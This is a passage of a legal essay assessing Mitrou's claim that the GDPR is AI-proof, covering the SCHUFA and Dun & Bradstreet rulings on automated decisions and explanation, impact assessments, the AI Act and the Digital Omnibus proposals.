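Mitrou calls the Article 22 right "quite narrow" and writes that it does not cover preparatory activities, such as creating the criteria for a profile. The Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the right's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency.

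A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency bases its scores on the assumption that people will behave like others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it had used or their weights. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

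The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

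The CJEU also noted that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank counted as making a decision. The bank would then have to disclose how the score was calculated, but it generally wouldn't have that information. SCHUFA would have it, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require SCHUFA to disclose it.

As a result, SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 as well as an ordinary legal ground under Article 6. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. The Wiesbaden court could identify only one exception, a provision of German law, and seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but held that any national law authorising such decisions must include safeguards against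 errors and discrimination, which it took from Recital 71. At least for those laws, this makes the recital's "should" a requirement, much as Mitrou had read it.

Mitrou's example of a preparatory activity still holds after the CJEU's ruling, because a company that chooses the criteria for a profile has not yet evaluated anybody. But the court expressly refused to treat a score for a particular applicant as merely preparatory, so Article 22 applies more broadly than her general statement suggests. This is important for AI because many companies sell predictions to customers who then make the final decision.

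The ruling has limits. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The CJEU set no threshold for "strongly", so a score may not count as a decision if lenders weigh it against other evidence and often depart from it. The question referred to the CJEU also concerned a score that one controller passes to another. If a provider of cognitive services ranks job applicants as an employer's processor, the employer has to explain the ranking and so would need a contract obliging the provider to supply the information.

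### From a recital to an article

Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. Mitrou derives a right to one from Recital 71, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" alongside human intervention and the chance to challenge the decision. A recital is a weaker basis than an article because courts use recitals to interpret the binding provisions, but a recital cannot create an obligation that those provisions lack. Since only the recital mentions an explanation, one could even argue that legislators considered a right to explanation and chose not to enact it. But Article 22 requires "at least" the listed safeguards, which leaves room for others. Mitrou also describes the right to explanation as a specific form of the right to information, and the CJEU later reasoned similarly.

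The CJEU's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* arose from a mobile operator's refusal to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and withheld more, citing trade secrecy. The information it did give her indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

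The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15, under which people can request access to their data. Article 15 uses the same phrase as Articles 13 and 14, "meaningful information about the logic involved", but people can invoke Article 15 after a decision. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It cited Recital 71 in support, but based the right on the wording and purpose of Article 15 itself.

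The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the controller must meet this duty even when the system is complex. This supports Mitrou's preference for explanations in words rather than code.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Mitrou had already cited work by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on such "counterfactual" explanations. A company might, for example, tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address two years longer. It can find this out by changing one input and running the model again, without analysing its internal workings.

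This method makes even opaque models partly explainable. But several changes might reverse a refusal, and the company can choose which to mention. The applicant also does not learn whether it is reasonable to give her address so much weight.

She also cannot easily check whether the explanation is true, which was a problem for CK. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted her to receive the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. An explanation that meets the CJEU's standard is easier to understand but harder for an individual to verify. The CJEU did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it reported to CK and the one it used.

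The CJEU held that a company that considers information a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not decide this in advance, so the CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The outcome resembles the Norwegian regulator's pragmatic solution, except that the company no longer makes the final decision on what to withhold.

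CK had a right to an explanation because the case concerned an automated decision under Article 22. Without the SCHUFA ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that the telephone operator had made the decision. SCHUFA has since simplified its score and given consumers free online access to it. PwC Legal connects these reforms with both judgments.

Another case concerns Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI, which contains its own right to an explanation. A Bulgarian telephone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the article covered its automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making*, 2025). The court in Sofia referred 17 questions to the CJEU in November 2024. The first is whether consumers have a right to know how a company generated their invoices and with what parameters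 (EUR-Lex, *YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025).

### Does Article 22 rule out unsupervised learning?

Mitrou reports a claim that Article 22 makes unsupervised learning impractical because decisions must be explainable. In supervised learning, the training examples are labelled with the right answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the program looks for patterns, such as groups of similar customers. The claim's proponents associate supervised learning with human oversight. They say unsupervised systems evolve on their own, so nobody may be able to trace how they reach a decision.

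How a developer trains a model does not determine whether she can explain its decisions. Labels give the program the right answers to learn from, but they don't reveal how it reaches its own. A neural network trained on a million labelled loans may combine hundreds of inputs in ways its developers cannot follow. By contrast, a program trained without labels might sort customers into four groups by income and missed payments, then place each new applicant in the group whose averages are closest to her own figures. The bank could easily tell her which group she was in and how many fewer missed payments would have put her in another.

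Mitrou also reports the replies that supervised models may be just as hard to explain and that an explanation can be useful without opening the "black box". She cites N. Diakopoulos's list of things a company could disclose, including how it collected and labelled the training data, which variables the model uses, the model's margin of error and what part humans played. Several of these would help an applicant challenge an individual refusal, though not all of them would explain it.

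Häuselmann makes a different objection, that unsupervised learning breaches purpose limitation because the processing itself determines the purpose. This is a fair criticism of a company that searches its customers' data for any pattern it might exploit. It is less convincing against a bank that groups customers to set their credit limits, because the bank knows its purpose from the start, even if it does not know which groups the program will find.

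Some of the writers Mitrou cites feared that the right to explanation would damage the AI industry. The CJEU's test should ease part of that fear, since companies don't have to publish their algorithms. But a company that cannot explain in plain terms how its model used a person's data is not allowed to use that model for decisions under Article 22, however the model was trained.

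## Do accountability duties make the GDPR AI-proof, and have later writers agreed?

People can contest an automated decision only after a company has made it. The GDPR also requires companies to examine their systems beforehand, whether or not anyone complains. Mitrou bases her favourable answer mainly on these duties.

The accountability duties follow from the principle of accountability in Article 5(2), which requires the controller to comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Under the old system, companies notified regulators of their processing. Now they have to adopt their own measures, such as policies, records and technical safeguards, and be able to show that these are adequate.

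Mitrou follows the UK Information Commissioner on what accountability requires for machine learning. Controllers must check, and be able to demonstrate, that their algorithms are "actually doing what we think they're doing" and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. She expects this to be difficult because many models have no decision tree that a person could follow, and because a controller may be unclear about its ultimate reasons for processing the data.

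An opaque model is easier to test than to explain. A bank can compare predicted with actual defaults, separately for men and women, even if nobody understands how the model works. But this comparison does not show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the bank will miss some errors.

Mitrou adds that accountability binds processors too. Article 5(2) names only the controller, but processors have related duties, including giving the controller the information it needs to demonstrate compliance. The photo app's developer depends on that information because she cannot inspect the provider's model.

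### The data protection impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a documented assessment of the risks that processing poses to people's rights. The controller must complete it before the processing begins if a high risk is likely. The relevant rights include freedom of speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination, as well as privacy. The GDPR does not define "high risk", but Article 35(3) lists three cases that always require a DPIA:

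- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data or data about criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

The first case resembles Article 22 but is not limited to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank whose employees genuinely review every refusal is outside Article 22 but still needs a DPIA.

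In other cases, the controller considers how likely and severe the harm is, given the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Mitrou thinks it "highly likely" that most machine learning applications need a DPIA. Many of them profile people or use sensitive data, the technology is new, and the results are complex and often unexpected. She also cites P. Schwartz, who would require a DPIA whenever a controller applies big data analytics to personal data, because nobody can fully specify the purposes in advance.

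The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines support her. They list nine warning signs, including scoring people, large-scale data processing and innovative technology, and advise that a project with two of them usually needs a DPIA. By that standard, even a large film recommendation service would probably need one.

A DPIA must contain at least four things. For a bank's credit model, they might look like this:

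1. **A description of the processing and its purpose.** The bank lists the data it uses, says what the score is for and names any legitimate interest it relies on.
2. **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** It asks, for example, whether it could predict defaults equally well without applicants' address histories.
3. **An assessment of the risks to people's rights.** The model may refuse applicants who would have repaid, or refuse women more often than equally creditworthy men.
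4. **The measures against those risks.** These could include regular tests for bias and a review by an employee with the authority to overrule the model.

A controller that omits a required DPIA or carries it out incorrectly risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. During a DPIA, the controller must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected. Mitrou sees this consultation as a way to find risks the controller would otherwise miss. She also expects providers of cognitive services to help the developers who use them. This is sensible because the provider knows how it trained the model and the developer knows what her app will do with the results.

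If the DPIA reveals a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing. The regulator can give written advice or use its corrective powers, which include banning the processing. But the controller decides whether the remaining risk is high. A company that underestimates the risk does not have to consult anyone, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment.

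Mitrou also admits that forecasting "is not an easy task", because an assessment covers only known or potential uses of a technology, and people often understand the consequences long after the technology appears. Controllers must therefore update a DPIA when they add features or pursue new purposes. This works for changes the controller makes itself, but less well when customers use a general-purpose service in ways its provider never considered. A provider that assessed its service for grouping holiday pictures may not have thought about shops using it to recognise suspected shoplifters. The shop would need its own DPIA, and would have to write it knowing less about the model than the provider does.

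### Mitrou's verdict

In Part C, Mitrou asks whether the GDPR deals sufficiently with AI. She answers that, because it is technologically neutral, the GDPR "will apply to AI when personal data is processed". In her opinion, it also contains "the elements to face the technological transformations". She names two tools, the DPIA and *data protection by design*.

Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means the controller must build safeguards into a system both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing itself. For example, the photo app's developer could design the app to compare faces on the user's phone instead of the provider's servers, and to delete the measurements of each face when the user closes her account. This duty obliges the controller to address the risks that a DPIA identifies.

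Mitrou does not think legislators should keep rewriting the law instead. She writes that laws like the GDPR are extremely hard to change and that technology would overtake each revision, so constant reform would create a vicious circle and legal uncertainty. The concern about technology overtaking the law also favours technologically neutral drafting.

This is a good argument against writing rules for particular technologies. It is weaker against amendments that would clarify a general rule, for example by specifying how much accuracy a controller must give up to use less data. Mitrou also calls reforming the law to reflect new technologies a possible "fallacy", a word she takes from Paul Nemitz. He used it for a different claim, that law is not precise or detailed enough to regulate complex technology. One can reject that claim and still want to amend the GDPR.

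### Do these duties resolve the conflicts?

A DPIA does not remove the conflicts with consent, purpose limitation and data minimisation that Mitrou describes earlier in the study, because those conflicts are substantive. The voice assistant's maker can thoroughly assess its plan to extract biometric traits from old recordings, but the new purpose remains incompatible with the old one. Similarly, a company that cannot remove someone's data from a trained model still cannot do so after documenting the problem in detail.

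Data protection by design goes further because it requires changes to the system itself. But Article 25 binds controllers, while Recital 78 merely encourages the makers of products and services to take data protection into account. The photo app's developer is therefore responsible for the app's design, even though she bought its most important component ready-made. Article 25 binds the component's provider only if the provider is also a controller.

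Mitrou could reply that most of the conflicts are matters of degree. Whether data are "necessary" or a new purpose is "compatible" depends on facts that legislators cannot know in advance. Vague standards acquire a definite meaning when organisations must decide such questions before deployment and give reasons that a regulator can reject. Documentation also has legal consequences, because a developer without records of its tests will struggle to convince a regulator that its model is anonymous.

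The reply works for a bank that can drop the address histories from its model, but not where no compliant design exists at a reasonable cost or where nobody outside the company reads the assessment. The two tools can make controllers confront the conflicts early, but regulators must still enforce the answers and engineers must still find systems that comply.

Mitrou recognises the danger of compliance that exists only on paper, which is one reason the study ends with ethics. She calls accountability and transparency "mere tools" for protecting values. Following Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, she treats ethics as the basis for genuine compliance with the law rather than an alternative to it, so that compliance does not become "box-ticking". When a controller weighs its interests against people's rights, it also has to judge what is good or bad for those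 people and for society.

She starts from human dignity, which a company violates if it treats a person merely as a means to an end. Even if automated decisions were fairer and more efficient, she writes, they might dehumanise people. An applicant might reasonably want to speak to someone at the bank even if the model's prediction is correct.

Mitrou also mentions a debate about whether to create a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". She does not say whether she supports them. The GDPR permits profiling in general, so if Europeans needed a right not to be profiled at all, the GDPR would not be AI-proof by her definition.

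### Other answers to the same question

The study's downloads and reposting in Greece show that it circulated, but not whether readers accepted its argument. Evidence that later scholars built on it is harder to find. The works below are best read as separate answers to Mitrou's question rather than replies to her.

Sartor and Lagioia's study for the European Parliament, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020), is the closest in purpose to Mitrou's. They conclude that AI and the GDPR are compatible, but that the Regulation gives controllers too little guidance and its rules need more concrete detail. Their study became a standard reference, and *AI Meets the GDPR* directs readers to it. They differ from Mitrou mostly in emphasis. She treats vague terms as a drawback that a lasting law must accept, whereas they see a practical problem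 for companies that want to comply.

Paal, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law And Vice Versa*, disagrees with her more fundamentally. He thinks that the GDPR's main principles directly conflict with how AI works, and that its drafters evidently did not consider AI enough. He considers the Regulation immensely burdensome for controllers and likely to limit what AI applications can achieve. He therefore suggests that legislators consider a separate legal basis for processing with AI.

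Mitrou sees many of the same conflicts, so the disagreement is mainly about the remedy. A separate legal basis would spare developers the uncertainty over consent and legitimate interests. They would still be unsure how much data they may use and when they may reuse it, unless legislators also relaxed the principles that limit both. People's protection would then depend on the conditions attached to the new basis.

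De Gregorio (2022), in *Data in the Algorithmic Society*, is closer to Mitrou. He would restrain private power by interpreting the GDPR rather than by seeking new rules. His interpretation would be guided by "European digital constitutionalism", the idea that constitutional values should also limit the power of technology companies. This resembles Mitrou's chapter on dignity and fundamental rights, but it gives courts a larger role than her verdict does. The later rulings on credit scores fit his approach well, because the EU's highest court strengthened people's protection by interpreting the existing text. Court cases are slow, however, as the *Dun & Bradstreet* dispute showed.

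### The AI Act: new rules beside the GDPR

EU legislators supplemented the GDPR with the AI Act of 2024, which bans certain uses of AI and imposes duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data and document how the system works. The Act thus covers makers, which Article 25 of the GDPR often does not cover. A bank that uses such a system must draw on the maker's information when it carries out its DPIA.

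The AI Act's adoption does not refute Mitrou, because the Act leaves the GDPR in force and covers dangers that do not involve personal data. She asked whether data protection law needed new principles, not whether it could deal with every risk of AI. But legislators evidently did not think that data protection impact assessments and data protection by design were enough for high-risk systems.

The EU has since amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Two parliamentary committees approved the agreed text on 2 June 2026 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, "Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light", 2026). The amendments took effect in July and postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (The National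 Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Even before those duties apply, the GDPR requires the bank to carry out a DPIA.

### The proposals to change the GDPR itself

The other Digital Omnibus bill, which is not yet law, is a more direct test of Mitrou's verdict because it would amend the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that, besides the disputed change to the definition of personal data, the bill would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions. This is close to Paal's idea, but it builds on an existing legal ground instead of creating a new one. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the bill keeps the DPIA and would introduce common templates and lists. Templates would make DPIAs easier to write and compare, but they could also encourage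 the box-ticking that Mitrou warns about.

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission's stated aim is to give companies legal certainty and make compliance easier while keeping the core of the GDPR intact. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects lower compliance costs and more innovation.

The privacy organisation noyb disagrees. In September 2026 it attacked a leaked draft by the Irish presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate. According to noyb's *KI* (2026), the draft would generally have allowed companies to use personal data for AI without consent and without weighing the interests in each case, including data about people who had never been their customers. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

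The effect of the new article depends largely on whether companies would still have to weigh interests case by case. Regulators and the Cologne court already accept that legitimate interests can justify AI training, so an article that merely confirmed this would change little. But if it settled the balance in advance in favour of companies, it would remove the step at which a regulator can say that a particular use goes too far.

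The Council announced the member states' position on 21 October in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position is more cautious than the draft noyb described. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, AI training would still rely on legitimate interests under Article 6, and people could object. The Commission would also have to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. White adds that it contains new safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models.

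The compromise has critics on both sides. The business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council has retreated from simplifying the GDPR. A coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) has appealed to legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel*, 2026). Lokke Moerel, a lawyer whom White cites, thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training would "create more issues than they simplify".

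Critics also object that the Commission proposed the changes without a full impact assessment. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors expect the bill to weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested access to their data to defend their rights as workers.

The Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its lead members presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026, according to Tar's (2026) *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. The draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the measures meant to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. noyb's *Ranking* analyses the more than 1,000 amendments that members then tabled on the GDPR and the EU's electronic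 privacy rules.

In October, observers expected the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. But its negotiations have paused because members of the largest group, the centre-right EPP, disagree with each other, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). So companies that train AI in Europe must still comply with the GDPR text that Mitrou analysed, more than a year after the Commission made its proposal.
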